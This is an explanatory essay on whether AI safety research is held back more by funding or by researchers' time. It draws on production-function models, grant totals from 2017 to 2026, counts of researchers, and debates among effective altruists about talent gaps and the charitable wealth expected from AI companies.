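# Is AI safety research limited by funding or by researchers' attention?

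## What does it mean for money or researchers to limit progress?

AI safety research is meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Most of it is technical. Researchers train AI models to behave as their developers intend, test them for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and try to explain models' behaviour from their internal workings (interpretability). A smaller, more mathematical branch, agent foundations, studies idealised reasoning and decision-making. Policy work on laws and standards has the same aim but needs different skills, and "AI safety research" here means only the technical work unless policy is mentioned explicitly.

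AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety teams, which they fund from revenue and investors' money. Nonprofits do much of the remaining safety research. They include METR, which measures what AI models can do, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000 and the first organisation devoted to AI alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend. Nonprofits get most of their money from philanthropy, and the largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. University groups and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also do safety research. Taxpayers fund the government bodies and much of the university work.

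Funders and researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about what limits AI safety research. Some say there is too little money, and others say too few capable people choose to work on it. The answer matters to anyone deciding how to help. A software engineer can retrain as a safety researcher, or keep a better-paid job and donate part of the salary. A foundation can pay for another research team, or for temporary fellowships in which newcomers do research under a mentor.

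Such choices depend on marginal value, the extra progress from one more unit of an input, such as one researcher or one million dollars, while the other inputs stay the same. An input is a binding constraint if a little more of it would add progress, while more of the others would add little or none. Neither term describes whether the total is large enough. Gilson (2026) reports that Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has calculated how much money should move from the AI race into safety research, and that the sums are very large. Jones may well be right, but a field that should have ten times its budget can still be unable to use another million dollars well this year.

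### A field with fixed proportions

Suppose that each researcher costs $200,000 a year, overheads included, and that 1,000 capable people are willing to do the work. Suppose also that nothing can stand in for a researcher, and that a researcher without a salary produces nothing. Economists call this a fixed-proportions (or Leontief) production function. The number of researchers at work is the smaller of two quantities:

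researchers employed = min(budget ÷ $200,000, people willing)

With $150 million a year, the field employs 750 of the 1,000 people available, and 250 wait for funding. Progress is limited by money, because another $1 million would employ five of those waiting, while another willing person would have to wait too. With $300 million a year, the field employs all 1,000 people for $200 million and leaves $100 million unspent. Progress is then limited by the number of people, because another capable person could be hired immediately, while another $1 million would add nothing. The limit changes from money to people at $200 million, which is just enough to employ everyone.

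That switching point depends heavily on the cost of a researcher. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* estimates that $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years of career transitions and independent research. It is an appeal on behalf of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and projects. At $100,000 per researcher, a budget of $150 million would employ every candidate and leave $50 million unspent. At $400,000 per researcher, even $300 million would leave 250 candidates without funding. Two people can therefore agree about the budget and the number of candidates but disagree about whether money or researchers limit progress, because one is thinking of independent researchers and the other of people who could work at an AI company.

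In the original $300 million case, the field has an absorptive capacity of $200 million a year. Absorptive capacity is how much extra money, or how many newcomers, a field can use well in a given period. The period matters because people take time to train and organisations take time to grow. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future giving, projects that the amount donors want to give will rise from $0.22 billion in 2025 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion. About $20 billion would accumulate unspent between 2028 and 2032. In the model, the field could absorb the full $6.84 billion a year from 2033 and more than twice that by 2035, when money would again be the scarce input. The projection rests on guesses about future gifts, but its structure is sensible, because the main limit on progress can change twice in a decade and people who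 identified different limits at different times could all have been right.

### When money and people can replace each other

Real research is looser than the fixed-proportions example. An employer with more money can hire engineers and assistants, so that a scarce researcher spends more hours on research. An employer with more applicants and the same budget can pick better ones. The standard way to let inputs substitute for each other is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists first used to relate a country's output to its labour and capital:

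P = A × M^a × L^b

Here P is progress, M is the money the field spends in a year, L is the number of capable people willing to work in it, and A is everything else that affects the field's productivity. The exponents a and b are elasticities, so if a is 0.5, one per cent more money yields about half a per cent more progress. As long as both exponents are between zero and one, each additional dollar or person adds some progress, but less than the one before. More money also makes an additional person more valuable, and vice versa.

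If both exponents are 0.5 and the field again has $150 million and 1,000 people, one per cent more money ($1.5 million) and one per cent more people (ten) each raise progress by half a per cent. One more capable person therefore adds as much progress as another $150,000 a year. With $300 million and the same 1,000 people, the figure is $300,000. In general, one more person is worth (b ÷ a) × (M ÷ L) dollars. More money and more people both raise progress at either budget, unlike under fixed proportions, where only one of them did at each budget. Asking which one "is the constraint" is therefore no longer useful.

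The useful comparison is how much progress each input adds per dollar. Suppose a fellowship programme spends $600,000 for each capable researcher it adds to the field, after accounting for fellows who leave. If that researcher stays for six years, the cost is $100,000 a year, and at the $150 million budget the programme produces more progress than spending the same money directly on research. If the researcher leaves after three years, the cost rises to $200,000 a year and direct spending produces more. The exponents matter as much as the costs. With b at 0.75 and a at 0.25, a researcher is worth $450,000 a year, which is more than either version of the programme costs. These exponents are invented for the example, and much of the real disagreement is about their values.

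The advice also depends on how easily one input can replace another. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who divides money between research and influence over AI developers to raise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, turns out well. When research and influence were perfect substitutes, nearly all the money went to research, which was cheaper. When they were very poor substitutes, the funder had to spend fast to build up influence, which was scarce. The model doesn't compare money with people, because it counts skilled researchers as part of the stock of research that money builds. It does suggest diminishing returns, since multiplying the $4 billion starting capital by ten only roughly doubled the modelled measure of success, from 0.32 to 0.67. A reader who checked the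 equations reported mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable, so the direction of these results deserves more trust than their size.

Some people in the field object to the word "constraint" because more money and more able people each get more AI safety research done. On a factory line, by contrast, the slowest machine sets the pace, and speeding up any other machine achieves nothing. They argue that people who call the field "talent constrained" can only mean that progress responds somewhat more to people than to money, and that they seldom offer evidence even for that. The difference is also unlikely to be large, because funders choose every year between hiring researchers and training new ones. If training bought more progress per dollar, they would move money into it until the advantage was gone.

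The reply draws on the mathematics of optimisation, where every limit has a shadow price (or dual variable) that measures how much the best achievable result would improve if the limit eased by one unit. For the factory line, the shadow price is positive at the slowest machine and zero at all the others. In a smoother problem, several shadow prices are positive at once, and their ratios give the rates at which one input can replace another without changing the result. The factory is thus an extreme case of the same calculation, and in both cases one constraint can be described as tighter than another.

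Both points seem correct to me-free arithmetic, so the live issue is how well funders do the balancing.

*(Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should read "Both points hold, so the live issue is how well funders do the balancing.")*

Funders can move money between budgets in weeks, but a new researcher may need years of training. A sudden rise in funding can therefore leave the field short of researchers for a long time, even if every funder acts sensibly.

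*Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), an essay from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, defines a cause as limited by a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than funding equal to the worker's salary. In the fixed-proportions field with $300 million, the worker adds a researcher and the salary adds nothing, so the field has a talent gap. With $150 million, both add the same amount, because the salary would hire someone just as good from the queue. This holds only if the people in the queue are interchangeable. If the best researchers achieve many times what the typical one does, a field can turn away hundreds of applicants and still gain far more from one exceptional person than from one more salary.

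### Three meanings of researcher attention

Researcher attention is the working time that people who can contribute to AI safety choose to spend on it. People use the term in three senses, and money affects each one differently.

In the simplest sense, researchers limit progress when too few people are willing to do the work. The 1,000 in the example is the number who are willing, and fellowships and higher pay can raise it.

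Attention can also mean the share of the wider machine-learning field that takes an interest in AI safety. A professor who steers two doctoral students towards interpretability adds to safety research without using safety funders' money, because a university or a science agency already pays the salaries. 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* argues more generally that capable people can often find existing institutions to pay them, which is one reason an extra person often seems to add more than an extra $100,000.

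The third sense is the hours of senior people. Newcomers need someone to suggest problems, read drafts and notice when a project has failed. Suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 willing people can supervise others, and that each can supervise five. The field can then make good use of 600 people, at a cost of $120 million. That leaves $30 million of the $150 million budget unspent, although 400 willing people are still waiting. Someone who counted only applicants and dollars would conclude that money was the limit.

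A shortage of excellent researchers can also become a shortage of money. Many in the field agree that having ten times as many researchers as good as the best twenty would make a huge difference. But nobody can identify them in advance, and some argue that they need five or even ten years of work before they stand out. If so, finding more of them would mean paying many promising people for years, most of whom would turn out to be good but not excellent.

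### Why an organisation and its field can lack different things

The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers. Its reference entry *Constraints on effective altruism* describes two organisations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable to hire. The other has under $1 million, just enough to cover its costs, and has had to turn away several suitable people. Both organisations could exist in the same field in the same year.

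An organisation can run short of money even when its field has plenty, because money comes with conditions. *We need unhobbled donors* points out that METR cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation, since an evaluator must be credibly independent of the companies whose models it tests. Policy groups face a legal constraint, since most AI safety money in the United States is tax-deductible and the law limits how much tax-deductible money a group can spend on lobbying.

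A field can have more willing people than jobs while a well-funded employer still cannot fill a post. In *Prometheus's Shortform*, one applicant put the chance of acceptance at 0.25 per cent at best. There can still be a real shortage at those odds if the employer needs someone to lead a team and the applicants are not yet able to work without a leader. 80,000 Hours adopted a similar view in 2019, when it added a note to its essay that recommended discussing specific skills instead of talent in general.

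Some organisations have enough money and researchers and still cannot grow. *Eight Fundamental Constraints for Growing a Research Organization* (Wildeford, 2024) draws on Wildeford's experience of running one. The first constraint it lists is whether there is enough important, neglected and tractable work for another researcher to do. A survey in which most organisations report trouble hiring, or most report trouble raising money, is therefore weak evidence about the whole field unless it also establishes which skills they were looking for and which money they were free to accept.

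## How much money and how many people does AI safety research have?

Nobody publishes official statistics on AI safety research, so the available totals come from people who add up grants in databases and count names on staff pages. These totals can differ several-fold depending on whether they include policy work, company teams or university groups.

### Grants since 2017

Grants are the easiest part to count, since most large funders list them publicly.

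| Year | Total | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $9 million | All AI safety spending, as the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated it |
| 2019 | about $40 million | Spending by effective altruist donors, which 80,000 Hours estimated from Open Philanthropy's grants |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | The philosopher Toby Ord's range for work to reduce AI risk |
| 2023 | about $80 million | Grants from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund |
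| 2025 | about $550 million | Grants from eight funders, policy work included |
| 2026 | about $1.8 billion | What eleven funders expect or seem likely to give |

The totals for 2019, 2023, 2025 and 2026 leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The 2017 and 2020 figures are looser, and it is unclear how much company work either includes.

The last two rows are sums of these amounts, many of them best guesses from public information:

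| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
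| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons, a new fund with several backers | none | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | about $19 million | about $23 million |

Some money is counted twice because funders also give to each other, but the overlap is too small to change the total much. Coefficient Giving supplied over 70 per cent of the 2025 total. It has acknowledged that it holds a large share of the field's philanthropic money and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots.

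Differences in how grants are counted can explain some, but not most, of the rise from $80 million to $550 million in two years. The 2025 figure includes more funders, and Coefficient's part of it comes from two broad funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Funders also tend to record a grant in the year they award it, even if the recipient spends it over several. For example, in 2021 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, $11 million to last five years. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports a single grant of $36 million to the nonprofit Redwood Research in November 2025, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its recipients that year.

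The 2026 figure is less reliable than the others. The Longview entry, for example, doubles what the organisation moved in the first half of the year. The largest entry is at least consistent with what Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith in late summer. He said Coefficient had already spent more than twice as much as in all of 2025. It was then on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes, so AI safety would receive about half.

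The model of future giving in the previous section put donors' intended giving at $0.22 billion in 2025 and the amount the field could responsibly use in 2028 at $0.92 billion. Funders seem to have given more than twice the first amount in 2025, and they plan to give nearly twice the second amount in 2026. Either the model defines the field more narrowly, or it underestimated how much the field can absorb, or some of the 2026 money will be spent badly.

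### Spending that grant totals miss

AI companies do not publish what they spend on safety research, so outsiders estimate it from staff numbers. One estimate for 2023 put the combined spending of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a London start-up, at $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It was calculated by multiplying the size of each company's safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover overheads, which brought the cost of an OpenAI or Anthropic researcher to about $600,000 a year. The estimate is probably too low, because the doubling was based on the accounts of nonprofits, and companies give their researchers far more computing power than a nonprofit could afford.

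Government funding is harder to compare. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. This was more than the three philanthropic funders gave that year, but it covered more than one year and not all of it was for research. The US National Science Foundation committed $20 million over 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million.

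A single donation can also dominate the funding totals. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million. Charts of AI safety funding usually exclude this donation, which is reasonable because the institute spent far less than that on research in the following years. Counting money held instead of money granted would make the field's funding history look completely different.

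### Counting researchers

Early headcounts were guesses of about 30 people in 2017, about 50 in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. Stephen McAleese has since counted the people in the field twice, organisation by organisation. He counts in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one.

In 2022 he listed the organisations he knew of and estimated the staff of each from its website, its publications, LinkedIn and, where possible, people who worked there. He estimated that there were 277 technical researchers, with a range from 99 to 558, and 86 people in policy and other non-technical work. Eighty of the 277 were not at any of the listed organisations. They were mostly independent researchers, fellows and doctoral students whom he found through their posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion.

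McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has 604 technical full-time equivalents (FTEs) at 67 active organisations, and about 500 non-technical FTEs. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and research output, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. By his count, the largest technical teams are at the UK's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40, METR with 31, and Google DeepMind and the research nonprofit Apart Research with 30 each. Most of the rest have ten or fewer.

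The two counts together imply growth of nearly 30 per cent a year, but some of that comes from McAleese finding organisations he had missed. His fitted curve gives 21 per cent, but it understates growth because it assumes that every organisation has had its present size since it was founded, which inflates the early years. For example, it puts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field, compared with about 50 on the curve, and McAleese agreed that the curve was too high.

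Another reader noticed that each revision had also raised the numbers for past years, and inferred that the true number of technical researchers might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than the latest count, or 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that part of the increase came from a change in his method, but he did not dispute that organisations were missing. When he posted *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* on the EA Forum, someone named several organisations he had never come across.

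There seems to be no 2026 count on the same basis. Growth of 21 to 30 per cent would bring the technical total to roughly 730 to 780, before correcting for missing organisations.

Estimates of the number of AI safety researchers depend heavily on who counts as a researcher, as is clearest at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In 2022, McAleese first estimated that it had 30 researchers. A reader thought that perhaps six people there did anything recognisable as alignment research. McAleese then counted 40 people on the group's website, including graduate students and interns, and settled on 25, but by 2025 he had lowered his estimate to ten.

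### Safety staff inside AI companies

Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or a little over 3 per cent of the companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. A Bloomberg Opinion column published the count in March 2026, after the companies declined to give the columnist staff numbers.

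The firm deliberately counted people broadly, including those with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and outsiders who report security flaws for a reward. It also defined safety work broadly, to cover security and protecting users from psychosis as well as alignment.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the numbers were too low, but again declined to supply their own. Anthropic said that all its main teams do safety work, and that the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many people it employs to reduce risks from advanced AI. xAI did not reply.

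McAleese's 2025 list has 85 technical safety researchers at three of the four companies and no entry for xAI. For Anthropic alone, McAleese has 40 and Glass.ai has 119. Both figures can be reasonable because they cover different groups. McAleese meant to include only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and he accepted that he might be undercounting them. Glass.ai looked for anyone whose job is to make the company's products safe, which includes many people who would not call themselves alignment researchers.

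The choice of headcount also affects estimates of spending. At $600,000 per person, McAleese's 85 researchers cost about $50 million a year and Glass.ai's 373 people cost about $220 million. Company spending may add either a tenth or two-fifths to the 2025 grant total, leaving aside disputes over salaries and computing power. Accepting Anthropic's objection that safety is part of everybody's job would raise the estimate further, but outsiders can't check that claim.

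### Does university research count?

University researchers study many questions that bear on AI safety without thinking of themselves as part of the field. They work on making models robust to unfamiliar inputs, explaining what models have learned, and training agents that avoid damage while they explore. Some people argue that there is enough of this work to rival everything the dedicated field does, even after discounting it heavily because it is only partly relevant.

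The best-known version of the argument starts from a headcount of academics in relevant areas and discounts their work by about 80 per cent. On this estimate, its proponent put their contribution as roughly equal to that of the dedicated field, and possibly larger. He also cited nine safety-relevant advances from universities over two decades. He conceded that he used headcounts because they were easy to get, and that weighing the value of each contribution would be better.

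One critic gave the estimate about a 30 per cent chance of being roughly right. He thought that alignment needs dedicated researchers, and that people working towards other goals will rarely solve its central problems. He estimated that the dedicated field had done about 70 per cent of the work by value. If discounting academic work by 80 per cent makes the two contributions equal, a 70–30 split implies a discount of about 91 per cent. The disagreement is therefore about whether an average academic paper in these areas is worth a fifth or a twelfth of a dedicated one, which nobody has measured.

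Other replies argued that general machine learning research gives safety researchers better tools, but that as the wider field grows and branches, less of each year's new work may be relevant to the problems alignment researchers care about. Others expected companies to overtake universities, because a company can't sell a hospital a diagnostic model that fails on unusual scans, and so must work on robustness. The proponent later said that his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound, which seems fair. The wider field is large enough that changing what a small fraction of it works on could matter more than a new grant programme, but the estimate depends too heavily on one guessed percentage to show how large the field really is.

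The range is even wider in dollars. Estimates of how much non-effective-altruist funding universities spend on AI safety run from $220,000 to $64 million a year. The low estimate counts only academics with ties to the movement, while the high one also includes related work by all other academics.

### Money per researcher

A ratio of money to people is useful only if both figures cover the same organisations. Grants pay for technical and policy work at nonprofits and universities, but for hardly any staff at AI companies or in government. Removing those two groups from McAleese's 2025 count leaves about 860 people. Dividing $550 million by 860 gives about $640,000 per person.

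The same calculation for 2023 gives between $190,000 and $280,000, depending on whether the 2022 headcount is adjusted upwards for a year of growth. Counting only the same three funders in 2025 lowers that year's figure to about $510,000. Grants have therefore grown considerably faster than the number of people McAleese counted.

Grants also pay for conferences, fellowships, advocacy and computing power, and some are meant to last for years, so $640,000 is not the cost of a researcher. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a nonprofit that raised more than $30 million in 2025, when it had 15 researchers. That is more than $2 million per researcher, but the money is also meant to pay for at least 15 more researchers, a new policy team, more than 20 fellows a year and three international workshops. If McAleese's count includes only half the people in the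 field, the ratio for the whole field falls to $320,000.

More importantly, the ratio is an average, so it doesn't show whether the next million dollars could employ anyone, which was the deciding question in the earlier example of a field with fixed proportions. One would expect the ratio to rise if funders were running out of people to fund, but also if experiments were becoming more expensive or if funders had started to give grantees several years of funding at once.

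The companies' spending figures are headcounts multiplied by an assumed cost per person, so dividing them by headcount only gives back that assumed cost.

### The money expected from OpenAI and Anthropic

Much larger sums may be coming. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated in May that the success of two AI companies had created about $370 billion in charitable assets. Her sum has three parts:

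- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, worth about $220 billion when the company was valued at $850 billion.
- Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their wealth. With 13 per cent of a company valued at $900 billion, that came to about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees might give about $60 billion, a figure she scaled up from someone else's estimate at a lower valuation.

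She then assumed that the donors would want to spend 10 per cent a year, or $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15 per cent, the total would be around $100 billion a year. Charitable giving in the United States totals about $600 billion a year.

The 10 per cent rate is the weakest assumption. Ransohoff chose it because foundations pay out 5 to 9 per cent of their assets a year and donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors a tax deduction before the money reaches a charity, pay out 20 to 25 per cent. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger called the rate "not a crazy assumption" but thought outcomes could vary much more than readers would guess from a single number. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replied that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1 or 1.5 per cent of their wealth a year. On $370 billion,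 that would be $4 billion to $6 billion a year. His rates describe personal wealth, not money already committed to charity, so they probably suit Anthropic's founders better than the OpenAI Foundation. But the foundation has also started slowly, promising to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, which is less than half a per cent of its stake.

Most donors who hold Anthropic shares have to wait before they can sell them or give them away. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, while OpenAI does not appear to have listed. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but that money belongs to the company. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days and the founders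 for up to a year. Other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, and in February they could sell up to $6 billion of shares between them. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, although at least one co-founder planned to give within weeks.

The founders' pledge is also only a promise. Anthropic's filing calls it voluntary and revocable, as Sataua (2026) reported before the listing in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Its value has changed with the share price and with estimates of the founders' holdings. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put it at $37.8 billion in March. It was nearly $80 billion by October and $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic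 also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, which Ransohoff's sum did not include, and matches some employees' donations at up to three to one. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the value of all these commitments depends on the value of the shares.

Most of the money is not earmarked for AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation also funds life sciences, help with AI's economic effects, and community projects, and what it calls AI resilience includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. About a quarter of its 2026 giving will probably go to AI safety. Transformer expects Anthropic's donors to support political campaigns and malaria prevention as well as safety nonprofits, and some of the nonprofits that monitor Anthropic will not take its employees' money. If a tenth of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would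 receive $3.7 billion a year, twice what funders expect to give in 2026. At Reich's rates, a tenth would be about $0.5 billion, less than Coefficient Giving alone is likely to provide this year.

Ransohoff mainly worries that there are too few organisations, and too few people able to run them, to use the money well. She calculates that $50 billion a year would pay for 67 organisations the size of Coefficient Giving. She questions whether there are $50 billion worth of projects that these particular donors would want to fund, though she doesn't doubt that American charities could absorb that much.

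Nonprofit workers have objected that the people she wants to recruit already exist. The United States has more than 1.5 million charities, and 88 per cent of them run on less than $500,000 a year. The same $50 billion would cover 200,000 grants of $250,000, each of which would transform a small charity. These critics think the shortage is of organisations that impress donors from the technology industry, who overlook experienced and badly paid staff. Others replied that many existing charities do not offer what these donors want to fund, and that someone would have to change the donors' minds.

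The objection is strong for food banks and clinics, but it doesn't apply well to AI safety research. McAleese found 67 active technical organisations in the world, not 1.5 million. If all of them doubled their staff in a year, as FAR.AI intends to, the extra 600 people would cost about $390 million at the 2025 ratio, roughly a tenth of $3.7 billion. Some of the rest could fund new organisations, larger experiments and experienced managers from other charities. A growing research group needs such managers as much as a clinic does, but they could not supply its research ideas.

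The money may also arrive late or not at all. In *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, written for a foundation that funds work on poverty, Hughes-Smith (2026) would not rely heavily on Ransohoff's figures, given how earlier billionaires' pledges turned out. *What if the third wave is a puddle* warns that charities are already changing their strategies and competing for donors who may never give on that scale. An AI safety group takes the same risk if it hires before the money arrives, but if it waits until the founders can sell their shares, it may not have trained anyone by the time the grants arrive.

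## Why have people argued that researchers' choices matter more than budgets?

Effective altruism grew out of the question of how to spend money well. Its most distinctive career advice was to take a high-paying job and give away much of the salary, which its members call earning to give. In 2015 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours called the movement's focus on money one of its more serious mistakes, because most of the causes it supported, including AI safety, were shorter of people than of funds. With later additions, the argument runs as follows:

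1. Progress in AI safety research depends on rare skill and judgement.
2. People who have them can already earn a living from this work, because universities, companies and governments will pay them.
3. Donors' money has grown faster than the number of such people.
4. So one more capable person who chooses the field adds more to it than a donation equal to that person's salary.

Todd's essay touches on all three premises. 80,000 Hours developed the first two in a 2020 interview with him and put numbers on the third in 2021.

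The importance of each premise to the conclusion depends on who pays the newcomer's salary. Suppose a newcomer would produce W units of progress a year, and the next-best candidate would produce V for the same salary.

- If donors have money they can't spend, joining adds W and donating a salary adds almost nothing.
- If a university or company pays the newcomer, joining adds W and donating adds V.
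- If money is short and the newcomer takes a post that the other candidate would have filled, joining adds only W − V. Donating still adds V, so joining is better only if W is more than twice V.

Todd suggested in 2020 that the best applicant for a job could plausibly achieve twice as much as the next best. At exactly that ratio, joining and donating are equally valuable when money is short. The argument therefore depends heavily on the second and third premises, unless differences in ability are very large.

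### Skill that money buys badly

Anyone who pays for work they can't easily check has to trust the person doing it. Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours, imagined a donor who hires computer scientists with no particular concern about AI risk to study it. The donor can't tell from day to day whether the research is going well. The questions are vague, and the scientists can't guess which lines of work the donor would find most important. Todd concluded that only people who care deeply about the problem are worth hiring, however talented the others are.

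80,000 Hours gave a similar reason in 2020 why a company as rich as DeepMind can't simply buy a safety team. It said that researchers who want to know what will really make AI safe pick better problems than those who only find the topic interesting. Money can make people care only slowly, through fellowships and education.

Todd made an exception for work that donors can monitor, such as handing out malaria nets, where money is the main limit. By the same reasoning, the first premise should be weaker for the parts of AI safety where results are easy to check. An engineer can show whether a test of hacking ability works, but a theorist studying what could go wrong with far more capable systems may have nothing to show for years.

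The other argument for the first premise is that researchers differ greatly in ability but little in pay. A university may pay two people the same even though one produces several times as many papers, so it gets the better one's extra work for free. For a review of careers in biomedical research, 80,000 Hours asked four professors how much annual funding they would trade for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two were in the millions. These answers are weak evidence about AI safety because they come from four people in another field. They also don't show that hiring is the best use of money, since recruitment is slow, expensive and risky.

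*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people making machine learning more capable. It argued that hardly any of the 300 worked directly on the central difficulty, aligning systems that surpass their human supervisors. It said many did theory with little connection to real models, and most of the rest worked on loosely related problems or on methods that would predictably fail on such systems. A lack of money could explain the ratio equally well, but it is harder to see how it explains what the 300 worked on, because they already had time for research and had chosen to spend it on something else.

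"Talent" turned out to be a misleading word for what was missing. The note that 80,000 Hours added to Todd's essay in 2019 sent readers to a correction from the previous November, 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*. It listed the people that work on AI risk lacked:

- machine-learning researchers who understood alignment and could open up new areas
- operations staff who could run a small nonprofit or academic institute
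- strategy researchers who could break vague questions into manageable ones
- policy experts with the credentials for influential government posts.

Posts that require a narrower profile are harder to fill, so a shortage may mean that most people can't help relieve it. The correction limited the conclusion to people who fit one of the missing profiles, and still recommended earning to give or building up skills to many others.

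### Who else will pay them?

In 2015 the second premise looked plausible. 80,000 Hours argued that talented young scientists could usually find academic posts, and that two existential risk centres at Oxford and Cambridge universities had just won large AI safety grants but might not find enough good researchers to use them. By 2020 Todd thought that anyone above a certain standard in technical safety research could usually get a job at DeepMind, OpenAI, a nonprofit or a university.

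However, salaried researchers cannot always choose their topic. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy was about to make AI risk a priority. Its staff had asked to speak to 35 AI researchers, including likely sceptics, and had spoken to 25. Most of the 25 were broadly supportive but had spent little time on the question. Karnofsky thought the culture and institutions of their field gave them little reason to. Although they could already earn a living, they could not necessarily do so by working on safety.

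He wrote that senior staff time was scarcer than money at Open Philanthropy and that he could see few grants ready to make, which supports the view that money was not the main limit. But he wanted to use money to bring in people, by paying for academic centres, workshops and fellowships. He thought philanthropy was especially good at supporting a young field steadily over many years. On this view, a funder can change what researchers choose to work on, so budgets and choices are hard to treat as competing explanations.

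Another donor's reasoning that year shows how the second premise can hold for one kind of safety research and fail for another. The donor thought research with ties to mainstream machine learning was growing quickly and lacked people and organisational capacity more than money. MIRI, in contrast, needed money more. It had been training recruits but had missed its latest fundraising target, so a donation would probably pay for extra work within a year. The donor guessed that this difference favoured MIRI by a factor of five to twenty for someone giving money instead of labour, but stressed that the guess was very uncertain.

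The donor was not convinced that MIRI's research agenda, or anyone else's, would solve the problem, and wanted the field to pursue several. As AI improved, employers would want safety researchers to work on their immediate problems, and work on distant problems would depend more on donations. Outside salaries are therefore good evidence that people are the scarce input in research that companies and universities want, but poor evidence of this in agent foundations, which few besides donors will pay for.

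### Has money outrun people?

Todd's 2015 forecast rested on two expected sources of money. Open Philanthropy, which might eventually give away $8 billion, planned to increase its giving from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions. Todd estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold within a couple of years. He knew of nothing that would increase the number of researchers as quickly. AI safety already showed signs of a funding surplus. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants, and Open Philanthropy had added only about $1 million, which it judged enough to fund the remaining good proposals.

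In 2021, 80,000 Hours estimated that the money committed to effective altruism had grown by 37 per cent a year since 2015, to $46 billion, while the number of committed people had grown by 10 to 20 per cent a year since 2018, and faster before that. Todd illustrated the gap with round figures he called "semi-made-up". He assumed donors would employ 30 per cent of the people at $100,000 each, and that the money could yield 2 per cent a year for ever.

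About $18 billion of the 2021 total was the wealth of the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Todd warned that its value could easily fall by 80 per cent. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, so the last column below excludes the $18 billion from his example.

| | 2015 | 2021 | 2021 without FTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion | $32 billion |
| Yearly income from it | $200 million | $1,000 million | $640 million |
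| People | 2,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Cost of employing 30 per cent | $75 million | $225 million | $225 million |
| Income left over | $125 million | $775 million | $415 million |

Without FTX, money grows by a factor of 3.2 and the number of people by a factor of three, so most of the difference in growth disappears. The surplus still more than triples in dollars because it was large to begin with.

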